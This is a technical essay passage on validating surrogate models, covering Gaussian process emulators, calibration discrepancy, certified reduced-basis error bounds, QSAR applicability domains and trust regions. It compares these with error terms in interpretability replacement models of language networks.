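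The two runs would not have led her to the larger variance. With $\ell = 1$, they are most probable when $\sigma^2$ is 0.88, which is even smaller than the value she assumed. If she also chose $\ell$ to make them as probable as possible, the two equal outputs would push $\ell$ towards infinity, and the prediction would become a flat line at 1 with an error bar that shrinks to zero. A larger set of runs can mislead in the same way if it misses the places where the function varies.

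### What the error bar assumes

Bastos and O'Hagan describe how the assumptions can fail. Normality implies that the true output will rarely be more than two or three standard deviations from the prediction, and that it is as likely to be above as below. If the mean function has the wrong form, predictions can be consistently too high or too low in part of the input space. With the squared-exponential kernel, which is stationary, the covariance depends only on the distance between two inputs, so the emulator treats the target as equally changeable everywhere. If a wing's drag varies slowly at low angles and abruptly near the stall angle, a stationary emulator will tend to have error bars that are too wide at low angles and too narrow near the stall, where the engineer most needs them.

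The engineer also has to estimate $\sigma^2$ and $\ell$ from the runs. People often estimate them once and then treat the estimates as exact, which leaves out part of the uncertainty. Collins and colleagues favour a fully Bayesian treatment, which averages the predictions over all plausible values and can give better intervals when there are few runs. This helps when the engineer has the right kind of kernel but doesn't know its settings. It helps much less when the target is not stationary, because the averaging covers only the kernels she included.

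### Held-out runs

The engineer can check the error bars by making new runs. Comparing the emulator with the runs used to build it is no test, because it matches those exactly even if it is wrong elsewhere. She can also leave out one old run at a time and predict it from the others, which requires no new runs. Bastos and O'Hagan prefer a separate set of runs that covers the whole region where she intends to use the emulator. If she checked the $x^2$ emulator only between −1 and 1, she would miss its error at $x = 3$.

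Checking an emulator begins with the standardized error of each held-out run. If the emulator's assumptions are right, most of these errors lie between −2 and 2. One larger error may be a local problem, and a few more runs nearby will usually settle it. Several large errors with the same sign in one region suggest a wrong mean function. When the large errors occur close to the original runs, the length $\ell$ is probably too long, which makes the error bars near those runs too small. In the table, the prediction at $x = 0.9$ misses by only 0.21, but the run at $x = 1$ is so near that the error bar is tiny, and the standardized error is −2.2. The error bar is too small because the kernel implies slopes of around 1, while $x^2$ has a slope of nearly 2 there.

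At $x = 0$ the prediction misses by 1.07, five times as much, but the standardized error of −1.8 passes. Standardized errors test whether the error bars are the right size, not whether the predictions are accurate enough to use, so an engineer who needs drag to within 1% has to look at the raw errors too. Errors that are all very small compared with their bars also count as a fault, because the emulator is then more accurate than its error bars indicate and she may be doing runs she doesn't need.

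Interval coverage is the proportion of held-out outputs that fall inside their predicted intervals. About 95% should fall inside the 95% intervals. Coverage can reveal a problem that a single total can hide, when some errors are far too large and others are far too small, so they balance out. However, coverage is imprecise with 20 or 30 runs, and the outputs are correlated, so one miss makes another nearby more likely. Bastos and O'Hagan simulate from the emulator to find out how much coverage would vary if the emulator were correct.

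The correlations also matter for the errors themselves. If $y^*$ is the vector of held-out outputs, $\mu^*$ the emulator's predictions for them and $V^*$ the matrix of its predictive covariances, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$D = (y^* - \mu^*)^\top (V^*)^{-1} (y^* - \mu^*).$$

Without correlations, the distance $D$ would be the sum of the squared standardized errors. If the predictions for two neighbouring shapes have a correlation of 0.9 and the emulator is one standard deviation too low for both, the distance is $2/(1 + 0.9) \approx 1.1$, which is not unusual because the expected value for two runs is 2. If the emulator is one standard deviation too low for one shape and one too high for the other, the distance is $2/(1 - 0.9) = 20$. Each error is ordinary by itself, but the correlation makes errors of this size in opposite directions very unlikely under the emulator.

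Bastos and O'Hagan tested an emulator on a two-input function that is deliberately hard to emulate. They fitted it to 20 runs and tested it on 25 others. The squared standardized errors added up to 24.4, against an expected 25, and 23 of the 25 outputs fell inside their 95% intervals. The emulator looked fine on these measures, but its Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between the errors, was 70, when it should have been about 25 with a standard deviation of 12.

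The threshold for failing an emulator is a matter of judgement. mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, a documentation page for an emulation software package, treats a result in the outer 5% of the expected distribution as suggestive of a failure and one in the outer 0.1% as clear evidence. A distance of 70 is in the top 1% of the distribution that Bastos and O'Hagan derive, so it falls between the two thresholds.

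A single total doesn't show where the emulator fails, so they broke the distance down into uncorrelated errors, each belonging to one held-out run. Two errors stood out, both at small values of the first input, where the original runs had been sparse. They then added the 25 test runs and five new ones to the original 20. The estimated length for the first input fell from 0.24 to 0.18, and the variance rose from 3.3 to 4.9, so the old emulator had treated the function as smoother and flatter than it is. On a fresh test set the distance was still higher than expected, but by much less, and the emulator still seemed to underestimate the highest outputs. An engineer who reuses her test runs this way gets a better emulator but needs another set to check it.

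### From the simulator to the world

These checks all compare the emulator with the simulator, which is itself a model of the wing, with simplified turbulence and perhaps a smoother surface than any factory can make. A conclusion about the real wing is therefore subject to two errors, the emulator's error relative to the simulator and the simulator's error relative to the real wing. Held-out runs measure only the first. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, point out that an emulator adds a layer of uncertainty and assumptions to those of the simulator. Anything an analyst derives from the emulator, such as a ranking of the inputs by their influence on drag, is subject to that added layer too.

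Suppose the emulator predicts 400 newtons for a new shape, with a standard deviation of 6, and wind-tunnel tests on similar shapes suggest that the code's results are 15 newtons too low, with a standard deviation of 8. If the two errors are independent, the estimate for the real wing is 415 newtons, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6^2 + 8^2} = 10$. More runs of the code can reduce the 6 almost to zero, but they can't reduce the 8. An engineer who reports 400 ± 6 newtons for the real wing is giving an estimate of the code's output and leaving out the code's own error.

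Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, built the second gap into the statistics. Their setting is calibration, in which one adjusts a simulator's unknown parameters until it fits measurements of the real system. One of their examples uses data from a radiation release at Tomsk. If $z_i$ is a measurement at input $x_i$, the model is

$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

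where $\eta$ is the simulator, $\theta$ its parameters, $\varepsilon_i$ the measurement error and $\delta$ the discrepancy, the systematic difference between reality and the simulator at its best parameter values. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models with Informative Failures* (2020) explains that Kennedy and O'Hagan use two independent Gaussian processes, one for the simulator and one for $\delta$, so that both have an uncertainty at inputs where nobody has run the code or taken a measurement.

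### What happens without the discrepancy term

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) showed that fitting $\theta$ without $\delta$ can produce estimates that are both biased and overconfident. O'Hagan (2015) works through their example, a machine that turns effort $x$ into work, in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*. The simulator is a straight line, $\beta x$, and the true efficiency at low effort is $\beta = 0.65$. The real machine loses some work to friction, so its output, $0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)$, bends slightly below the line.

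With unlimited data and no discrepancy term, the fitted $\beta$ converges to 0.605 if the measurements cover efforts from 0.1 to 2, 0.565 if they cover 0.1 to 4, and 0.529 if they cover 2 to 6. The estimate depends on the range because a straight line can only follow the curve by becoming shallower. More data narrows the uncertainty around the wrong value. With 91 measurements between 2 and 6, the estimate is 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007, which puts the true value about 17 standard deviations away.

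O'Hagan then adds a discrepancy term $\delta$ with a mean of zero and no other information about its shape. Predictions inside the range of the data are now good and improve with more measurements, but predictions outside it do not improve. The uncertainty about $\beta$ becomes much wider and no longer shrinks around a wrong value, but the estimate still misses 0.65 because the data can't separate $\beta$ from $\delta$. For any value of $\beta$, some function $\delta$ makes the sum match reality exactly, so even perfect knowledge of the machine's output would leave $\beta$ undetermined.

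Additional knowledge about $\delta$ can break the tie. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value only with a realistic prior for the discrepancy. In O'Hagan's account, this prior sets the discrepancy and its slope to zero at zero effort and makes the slope negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, as one would expect of friction. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) argues that conditions on the slope of an unknown function are hard to obtain in practice, and uses rougher, qualitative information instead. *Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models* (2026) uses knowledge about the parameters. It holds each one close to an expert's best estimate and lets it vary with the input only if the data require it.

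A discrepancy term can be useful even when little is known about the discrepancy in advance. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) gives an example that estimates the strength of gravity from experiments that a simple model fits poorly. Adding the term widens the interval for the estimate enough to include the real value. A wrong value of $\beta$ may not matter to an engineer who only wants to predict within her data, but it matters to someone who wants to use $\beta$ as a fact about the machine. Good predictions don't show that $\beta$ is right, because wrong values predict equally well once $\delta$ compensates for them.

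### Discrepancy terms and error nodes

The corrections in a local replacement model look like discrepancy terms because both supply whatever the surrogate leaves out. They also create the same ambiguity. Suitable corrections make any transcoder match the network on the prompt the replacement model was built for, just as a suitable $\delta$ makes any $\beta$ fit the machine.

The discrepancy $\delta(x)$ represents the difference between a model and reality as a function of the input. Nobody knows it exactly, and mogp-emulator's *Discussion* even holds that it has no true value, because it is a convenient way to represent something very complicated. But an engineer can evaluate her estimate of it at a shape that nobody has tested and get a correction with an error bar. The result will be reasonable if the shape is similar enough to those she has measured.

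An error node is the exact residual on one prompt, so it has no uncertainty and does not predict the error on the next one. A researcher who changes Dallas to another city in the prompt has to run the original network again and record new errors. The old errors don't indicate whether the new ones will be small or will dominate the graph, as they did on the scrambled malware request.

The closest thing to an error node in the engineer's work is the difference between one wind-tunnel measurement and the code's prediction for that wing. She would plot many such differences and look for a pattern, and interpretability researchers could do the same with transcoder errors. The average reconstruction errors they publish are a crude start, because an average doesn't separate the prompts where the transcoder works from those where it fails. It also doesn't predict the error on any particular prompt,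 so researchers can't compute standardized errors or interval coverage from it, even though they have plenty of held-out prompts.

To do better, a researcher would need a model of how the error varies from prompt to prompt. For a Gaussian process, that requires a kernel, a measure of how similar two prompts are. Wing shapes have an obvious kernel because a small change in shape usually makes a small change in drag, but prompts have no obvious equivalent. Changing a single word can make a network compute its output very differently, while two long passages with no words in common may activate the same features. The researcher could measure similarity by the network's activations instead, but would then have to test whether prompts with similar activations have similar errors. It might only be possible to predict the size of the error and not its direction, but that would still help the researcher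 decide which graphs to distrust before reading them.

A researcher studying Haiku through a replacement model has one advantage over the engineer: he only has to infer from the replacement to the network, because Haiku is itself what he wants to understand and doesn't stand in for anything else.

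## Bounding the error without running the original

The $x^2$ emulator's error bar at $x = 3$ was far too small because it came from an assumed variance, not from the function itself. A reduced-order model keeps the target's equations, so an engineer can use them to bound its error. She substitutes the surrogate's answer into the full equations, measures how far it is from satisfying them, and converts that discrepancy into a guaranteed limit on the error, all without solving the full equations for the case in question. Engineers call surrogates with this guarantee certified reduced-basis models.

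### Projecting onto a few solutions

Suppose heat flows steadily through a part made of two materials. The engineer wants the temperatures for many values of $\mu$, the conductivity of one material. Once she has divided the part into small cells, she has to solve

$$A(\mu)\,u(\mu) = f,$$

where $u$ holds the unknown temperatures and $f$ the heating. She builds a reduced-order model as before, except that the columns of $V$ now come from full solutions at a few values of $\mu$. For any other $\mu$ she approximates the answer by $Vq$ and solves the much smaller system

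$$(V^\top A(\mu) V)\,q = V^\top f.$$

This works if the solutions for all values of $\mu$ lie close to a low-dimensional space. *Certified Reduced Basis Methods for Parametrized Partial Differential Equations* (Hesthaven, Rozza and Stamm, 2015) gives the example of a square elastic block made of nine smaller blocks, with eleven parameters that set their stiffness and the load. A reduced model with 53 basis vectors closely reproduces a full solution on a mesh of 4,152 elements. The book's heat-conduction example has two parameters and needs five basis vectors.

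### From residual to error bound

The reduced solution is $u_{\text{rb}} = Vq$. The residual $r = f - A\,u_{\text{rb}}$ is the amount by which it fails to satisfy the full equations. The engineer can compute $r$, but she wants the error $e = u - u_{\text{rb}}$. Because $Au = f$, the error satisfies $Ae = r$.

Suppose $A$ is symmetric and all its eigenvalues are positive, as they are for steady heat conduction, and let $\alpha$ be the smallest. Then $e^\top A e \ge \alpha \lVert e \rVert^2$. But $e^\top A e$ is also $e^\top r$, which is at most $\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert$. Putting these together and dividing by $\alpha\lVert e\rVert$ gives

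$$\lVert e \rVert \le \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\alpha}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is a stability constant. If it is small, some large errors produce hardly any residual, so the engineer can't conclude much from a small residual.

A system with two unknowns shows the whole calculation. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

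The reduced system is $2q = 1$, so $u_{\text{rb}} = (0.5,\, 0)$. Multiplying by $A$ gives $(1,\, -0.5)$, so the residual is $(0,\, 0.5)$ and its norm is 0.5. The eigenvalues of $A$ are 1 and 3, so the error is at most $0.5/1 = 0.5$. The exact solution is $(2/3,\, 1/3)$, so the true error is 0.37.

The bound can be larger than the true error by at most a factor equal to the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is 3 here. In this example the bound is 1.34 times the true error. In the ordinary norm, this limit would be useless for a large mesh, because the eigenvalue ratio grows as the cells get smaller. In *Reduced basis approximation and a posteriori error estimation*, Rozza, Huynh and Patera therefore insist on measuring errors in a norm that stays stable as the mesh is refined.

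Finding $\alpha$ for a large matrix takes a lot of computation, but a positive lower bound on $\alpha$ is enough, because using a smaller value only loosens the error bound. In the part made of two materials, $A(\mu) = A_1 + \mu A_2$, and neither $A_1$ nor $A_2$ has negative eigenvalues. So $v^\top A(\mu)v$ is at least $\min(1, \mu)$ times $v^\top A(1)v$ for every $v$, and $\alpha(\mu) \ge \min(1,\mu)\,\alpha(1)$. One eigenvalue calculation, at $\mu = 1$, therefore gives a lower bound for every conductivity. For harder problems, *Reduced Basis Methods* (2015) describes the successive constraint method, which derives a lower bound at any $\mu$ from lower bounds computed in advance at selected values.

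An engineer often needs only one number from the solution. Suppose she wants the first component of $u$ in the small example, where the surrogate's error in that component is $2/3 - 1/2 = 0.17$. The bound on the whole solution limits this error to 0.5. She can get a tighter limit because this component equals $f^\top u$, and the error in $f^\top u$ is exactly $e^\top A e$, which is at most $\lVert r\rVert^2/\alpha = 0.25$. *Goal-oriented error estimation for the reduced basis method* (2013) develops bounds for other outputs that also don't rely on the bound on the whole solution.

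### Choosing the next solution

The engineer also uses the bound to choose which full solutions to compute. She solves the full equations at one value of $\mu$ and builds a reduced model with a single basis vector. She then evaluates the error bound at a large set of candidate values, solves the full equations where the bound is largest, and adds that solution to $V$. She repeats this until the bound is below her tolerance at every candidate. Hesthaven and colleagues used 1,000 candidates for the heat problem and 7,500 for the elastic block. Checking a candidate requires only an evaluation of the bound, so a model with 53 basis vectors requires about 53 full solutions. The main alternative, proper orthogonal decomposition, computes full solutions at all the sampled values first and then compresses them.

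This greedy choice is practical only if the bound is quick to compute, but the residual involves the full matrix. The engineer therefore does the work with the full matrix in advance. With $A(\mu) = A_1 + \mu A_2$ and ten basis vectors, the residual is always a combination of 21 fixed vectors: $f$, the ten columns of $A_1V$ and the ten columns of $A_2V$. She computes the $21 \times 21 = 441$ inner products between them once. She can then combine those numbers to get the residual's norm at any $\mu$, which takes the same time whether the part has 100,000 cells or 10 million.

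Rozza and colleagues call the two stages offline and online. The offline stage can take far more computation than a single full solution, so it makes sense only when someone needs many answers or needs them quickly. One of their examples is a cracked support or aircraft engine, where engineers on site have to estimate the crack from measurements and then work out what load the part can still bear.

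The greedy procedure controls the error only at the candidates, and with eleven parameters even 7,500 of them leave most of the range unexplored. A new $\mu$ could fall in a poorly covered region. But the engineer computes the residual bound for each new $\mu$, so if the bound is too large she can add a solution there or reject the answer. The bound applies to that particular case, whereas held-out runs of an emulator give her only an estimate of how large its errors usually are.

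### Where the certificate weakens

The guarantee bounds the reduced model's error relative to the solution of the discretized equations. If the mesh is too coarse, the reduced model can be very close to that solution and still describe the heat flow poorly. *A Least-Squares Finite Element Reduced Basis Method* (2020) notes that the successive constraint method gives a rigorous lower bound for the stability constant of the discretized problem, but that this bound may be larger than the constant of the exact equation. The guarantee also doesn't cover the difference between the equations and the real part, for which the engineer still needs measurements.

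Even for the discretized equations, the method needs a usable stability constant and a matrix that splits into a few fixed pieces with coefficients that depend on $\mu$. If the matrix doesn't split this way, engineers can approximate it by one that does, but they must then also bound the approximation error. Rozza and colleagues describe the available estimates as ranging from simple but less rigorous to fully rigorous but very cumbersome.

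Nonlinear equations are harder because $e$ and $r$ no longer have a linear relation. For steady fluid flow, where the nonlinearity is quadratic, Rozza and colleagues reported in 2008 that rigorous bounds existed but were complicated and limited to very few parameters. They could not cite any rigorous bound for non-polynomial nonlinearities.

In transport-dominated problems the basis is often inadequate. For example, if a pulse of dye one cell wide drifts along a channel of 100 cells, its 100 possible positions are 100 perpendicular vectors. Any ten basis vectors therefore capture only a tenth of the pulse's squared size, averaged over those positions. The residual bound could still be valid here, but it would be large, so the engineer would know that her surrogate was inaccurate.

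Long time spans can make the bound looser as well as the surrogate less accurate. An error in one time step carries over into the next, and a guaranteed bound has to allow for the fastest growth that the equations permit. Errors die away in steadily diffusing heat, but in unsteady flow the bound can grow exponentially. Hesthaven and colleagues write that this restricts it to modest times and Reynolds numbers.

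### The same bound in a deep network

A deep network resembles such a time-dependent problem, with layers in place of time steps. Researchers know its equations exactly, because they have the weights. Suppose that at every layer the transcoder's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the MLP's for any input it might receive, and that the original layer can enlarge a difference between two residual streams by a factor of at most $L$. If $E_\ell$ bounds the distance between the original network's residual stream and the replacement model's after $\ell$ layers, then

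$$E_\ell = L\,E_{\ell-1} + \varepsilon, \qquad E_0 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_n = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}.$$

With invented values of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $L = 1.5$ over 17 layers, the bound is $0.2 \times (1.5^{17} - 1) \approx 197$, almost 2,000 times the error at a single layer. About a third of it comes from the first layer's error, which the 16 later layers enlarge about 657 times. Bringing the bound down to 1 would require a transcoder with a per-layer error of about 0.0005. The bound depends much more on $L$ than on $\varepsilon$. With $L = 1.1$ it would be 4.1, and with $L = 0.9$ it would be 0.8 and could never exceed 1, however many layers the network had.

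The design of a transformer pushes $L$ above 1. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an existing error stays there and the layer's response to it is added on top. If the researcher knows only that the response can be up to half the size of the error, he has to allow for $L = 1.5$. The response might in fact partly cancel the error, but he would have to understand the layer to prove it.

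The figure of 197 also rests on the assumption that the error at every layer points in the direction that later layers amplify most. Errors in a real network will probably point in many directions and partly cancel. Researchers can measure how errors grow by perturbing the network, but this gives typical growth on the prompts tested, not a guaranteed bound.

We also don't have $\varepsilon$, because the bound needs a maximum error and published reconstruction errors are averages over many tokens. The engineer can get her residual for one case with little computation, from numbers she has stored. But to get the transcoder's error on one prompt, a researcher has to run the original MLPs, and at that point he could run the whole network and record the exact errors. A bound is useful to him only if it covers a set of prompts, most of which he hasn't run, so he must bound the transcoder's error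 over the entire set.

### Proofs about small networks

Some researchers have used an explanation of how a small network works to shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on that accuracy with as little computation as possible.

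The most direct proof runs the network on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, and that number quickly becomes impractical for longer inputs. To find a proof that needs less computation, the researchers worked out what the networks compute. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

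They also proved that a network of this kind must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler ones, with the same largest and last numbers and at most three distinct values. For example, if it is right on (5, 5, 40, 12), (9, 9, 40, 12) and a few others like them, it is right on (5, 9, 40, 12). Checking only the simpler inputs takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, by treating the attention scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to and assuming the worst about everything this leaves out. The best of them takes about $2^{21}$ operations and proves an accuracy of only 70.2%.

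The researchers prove that their calculation gives a valid lower bound for any network with this architecture, so a mistaken explanation makes the bound weaker but not false. This lets them use the bounds to grade explanations. Among proofs that treat the attention scores in the simplified way, the bounds were tighter for networks where the simplification was more accurate, though the relation was loose and accounted for only 41% of the variation even in the clearest case. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the approach as a way to test any explanation of a network's internal causes for both accuracy and simplicity. Both are necessary because the brute-force proof gives a perfectly tight bound without explaining anything.

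Worst-case assumptions loosen bounds substantially, even in a network with one layer. Suppose two parts contribute $y$ and $-y$ to a score, where $y$ is between 0 and 10. The total is always zero, but a proof that minimises each part separately lets $y$ be 0 in the first and 10 in the second, which gives a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this looseness by moving the average of one part into the other before minimising. Without that step, their 70.2% bound falls to 34.9%.

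They could not always find such a remedy. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a very simple one. Simplifying the whole product causes a small error. When the researchers instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why small errors don't build up. If so, a better transcoder would not be enough to fix the bound of 197, and researchers might have to accept arguments about typical errors instead of guarantees, a possibility that Gross and colleagues raise.

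*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a method from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) for finding a circuit (a small part of a network) that provably agrees with the whole network over a continuous region of inputs. The method can also prove that the agreement survives changes to the rest of the network and that the circuit is minimal. Like the proofs of Gross and colleagues, these proofs apply only to small models so far, and they don't rule out other circuits that meet the same conditions.

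*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a declared set. One of its methods installs the program as the circuit's attention mechanism and adjusts only parameters that have no effect once the program is removed. This makes the proof easier, but the proof is then about the modified network. It would help someone willing to deploy that version, but it would not explain a model already in use.

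### Certifying one layer at a time

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the transcoder's error for one layer of a language model at a time. They take a sentence, allow synonyms for its words, and form a continuous region around the activations that these variants produce at a given layer. They then use software for verifying neural networks to prove that no coordinate of the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's by more than some $\delta$ anywhere in the region. They search for the smallest $\delta$ they can prove, and separately for inputs that make the difference as large as possible. The true maximum lies between the largest difference they find and the smallest $\delta$ they prove.

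They applied this mainly to GPT-2, with transcoders and with sparse autoencoders, which have an easier task because they reconstruct the residual stream from itself. At layer 1, they proved for a typical sentence that the autoencoder's error was below 1 in every coordinate. This is not very reassuring, because changes of wording shift GPT-2's residual stream by similar amounts. The stream has 768 coordinates, so an error of 1 in each would be a distance of nearly 28. The errors were generally larger for transcoders and grew in later layers. Both limits rose together, so weakness in the verification software does not fully explain the growth.

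When Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty on the size of its possible error, the provable bound fell by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. They attribute this to GPT-2 itself, whose predictions can also change when a word is replaced by a synonym. That seems plausible, and it means a surrogate could be accurate throughout a region while an explanation based on one sentence in that region fails for another.

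The attention patterns that researchers freeze in a local replacement model may also change with the wording of the prompt. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compute guarantees for attention over a bounded region of inputs, including guarantees that the most attended tokens stay the same. Researchers could use such a guarantee to judge how far from the original prompt a frozen pattern remains reasonable, although it would not guarantee that the pattern's exact weights are correct there.

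Bounds for separate layers do not by themselves give a bound for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff build the region at each layer from sampled activations, and some variant of the sentence could produce an activation outside it. They would have to prove that every output from one layer's region falls inside the next layer's region. Each region must then be large enough to contain those outputs but small enough for the software to prove a useful bound. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region they used for the autoencoder was about five times too small.

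## Marking out the range of inputs where the surrogate may be used

Ladner and Althoff's proofs hold inside a small region around one sentence. Most surrogates come without a proof for any region, so their users have to decide from limited evidence which inputs to use them for.

### Tested conditions and conditions of use

The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012), a chapter of a US report on the reliability of computer models, uses falling balls to illustrate the problem. Experimenters have timed a basketball and a baseball dropped from 20, 40 and 60 metres, and a bowling ball dropped from every tenth metre up to 60. They fit a model of gravity and air resistance to these times and use it to predict how long a softball would take to fall 100 metres. The model needs only the ball's radius, its density and the height, so it gives an answer with an error bar.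 But the experiments included no softballs and no drops from above 60 metres.

A model's domain of applicability is the set of conditions in which its predictions and error bars are reliable. A cautious engineer might include only the three tested balls at heights between 10 and 60 metres, which would rule out the softball even at 40 metres. A more liberal one might include any ball whose radius and density lie inside the triangle formed by the tested balls. That would exclude a golf ball and arguably include the softball. But a softball differs from the tested balls in ways the model leaves out, such as surface smoothness. The council considers it an unsolved problem to define mathematically how near a new case must be to the tested ones, and leaves this to expert judgement.

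Engineers therefore distinguish the validation domain, where they have compared the model with measurements, from the application domain, where they mean to use it. The council takes these terms from a 2004 paper by William Oberkampf and colleagues. If the application domain lies inside the validation domain, the measured errors are a fair guide to the errors in use. If it lies outside, the engineer has to argue from physics that nothing important changes between the two domains, because a process that hardly matters in the tests may dominate in use. For example, a fluid model that leaves out boiling can match every measurement taken below the boiling point and still be wrong above it.

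How far a model can extrapolate also depends on the physics it contains. The council describes a cruder model of the balls with gravity but no air resistance, plus a statistical correction that depends on the ball's radius and density. It fits the tested drops well. But the correction doesn't come from the physics of air resistance, so the council trusts this model less than the one with a drag term to predict higher drops.

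The council concludes that calling a model "validated" is justified only if the claim specifies the quantity predicted, the accuracy and the domain of applicability. For example, "the model is valid" would become something like "the model predicts drop times for these three balls, dropped from 10 to 60 metres, to within 0.3 seconds".

### Distance from the training chemicals

Chemical regulators have made such a statement part of their procedure. They often need to judge a substance that nobody has tested, and one option is a quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR), a statistical model that predicts a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. In November 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, agreed that a QSAR offered for regulatory use should come with a defined endpoint (the property predicted), an unambiguous algorithm,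 measures of fit and predictive power, a mechanistic interpretation, and a defined domain of applicability.

Slides from CADASTER, a European research project on chemical hazards, define the domain as all molecules whose distance to the model is below a threshold. The distance can be any number that tracks how reliable the prediction is. The simplest one is the distance from the new chemical to the centroid, the average of the training chemicals. Another is leverage, which comes from linear regression. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each training chemical, consisting of a 1 followed by the chemical's descriptors (numbers such as its size or its solubility in fat), and let $x$ be the same list for the new chemical. Its leverage is

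$$h = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x.$$

If the linear model is correct and the measurements have noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the fitted prediction for a chemical with leverage $h$ is $\sigma^2 h$. The average leverage of the training chemicals is $p/n$, where $p$ is the number of fitted coefficients and $n$ the number of training chemicals. Modellers commonly set the leverage threshold at three times this average.

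Suppose a QSAR has 50 training chemicals and two descriptors, size and fat solubility, with a correlation of 0.8, so the larger molecules tend to dissolve better in fat. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be a new chemical's descriptors, measured in standard deviations from the training average. The formula becomes

$$h = \frac{1}{50}\left(1 + \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 - 1.6\,z_1 z_2}{0.36}\right).$$

A large, fat-soluble chemical with $z = (2, 2)$ has a leverage of 0.11, which is below the threshold of $3 \times 3/50 = 0.18$, so it is inside the domain. A large chemical that dissolves poorly in fat, with $z = (2, -2)$, has a leverage of 0.82 and is far outside. Both are 2.8 standard deviations from the centroid, so a rule based on that distance would treat them alike. A rule that checked each descriptor separately might admit both. The training set probably contains molecules that large and molecules that dissolve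 that poorly in fat, though it contains few or none with both properties.

Leverage depends only on the descriptors, just as the variance of a Gaussian process emulator depends only on where the runs are. A chemical with a reactive group that no descriptor records can have low leverage and still poison cells in a way that none of the training chemicals do. CADASTER's slides also mention disagreement between predictions as a measure of distance. This takes the outputs into account, but several models fitted to the same chemicals can give the same wrong answer. The mechanistic interpretation in the OECD's list helps here, because a toxicologist who knows how the training chemicals cause harm can consider whether a new one would act the same way.

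A stated domain is of little use if nobody checks whether individual cases fall within it. The OECD (2023) has since added principles and checklists for assessing single predictions and results that combine several predictions, as well as the model itself.

### Letting the boundary move

A designer who uses a surrogate to improve a wing can run the original whenever the surrogate suggests something promising. Trust-region methods use each of those runs to redraw the boundary. Let $f(x)$ be the drag that the full simulation gives for design $x$. At step $k$ the designer has a current design $x_k$, a surrogate $m_k$ and a radius $\Delta_k$ within which she trusts it. She finds the change $s_k$, no longer than $\Delta_k$, that reduces the surrogate's drag the most. Then she runs the simulation on the new design and compares the improvement she got with the one the surrogate predicted:

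$$\rho_k = \frac{f(x_k) - f(x_k + s_k)}{m_k(x_k) - m_k(x_k + s_k)}.$$

With commonly used constants, the rule for the next radius is

$$\Delta_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \Delta_k/4 & \text{if } \rho_k < 1/4, \\ \min(2\Delta_k,\, \Delta_{\max}) & \text{if } \rho_k > 3/4 \text{ and } \lVert s_k\rVert = \Delta_k, \\ \Delta_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

She moves to the new design if $\rho_k$ exceeds some small number $\eta$ below 1/4, and otherwise stays at $x_k$. The condition $\lVert s_k\rVert = \Delta_k$ means that the radius grows only when it limited her step.

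Suppose $\Delta_k = 2$ and $\eta = 0.2$. The surrogate predicts that drag will fall by 4.0 newtons, but it falls by only 0.6, so the ratio is 0.15. This is below $\eta$, so she rejects the design and cuts the radius to 0.5. From the same starting point, the surrogate now predicts a fall of 1.0 and the simulation shows a fall of 0.79. The ratio is 0.79 and the step reached the boundary, so she accepts the design and doubles the radius to 1.

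The smaller step did better because I chose the numbers so that the surrogate has the right value and slope at the starting design. The predicted gain is then proportional to the step ($2\Delta$), while the error grows with its square ($0.85\Delta^2$), so the ratio approaches 1 as the region shrinks. The method can therefore recover from a bad prediction by shrinking the region. If the surrogate's slope were 2 and the true slope 0.3, the ratio would approach 0.15, and shrinking the region would never help. Designers can usually avoid this by adding a correction that gives the surrogate the right value and slope at each new centre.

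The local replacement model has only half of that correction, because its constant error terms make it match the original network's values on the unaltered prompt but not its slopes. So if a researcher suppresses a feature slightly and the logit in the original network falls by only 15% of the predicted amount, they can't assume that the prediction would be proportionally more accurate for a smaller suppression.

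A trust region is also narrower than a domain of applicability. It concerns one quantity, around one design, in the direction the optimiser chose. A ratio near 1 gives the designer a reason to take the next step but almost no information about a wing on the other side of the region.

### Removing the strongest storms

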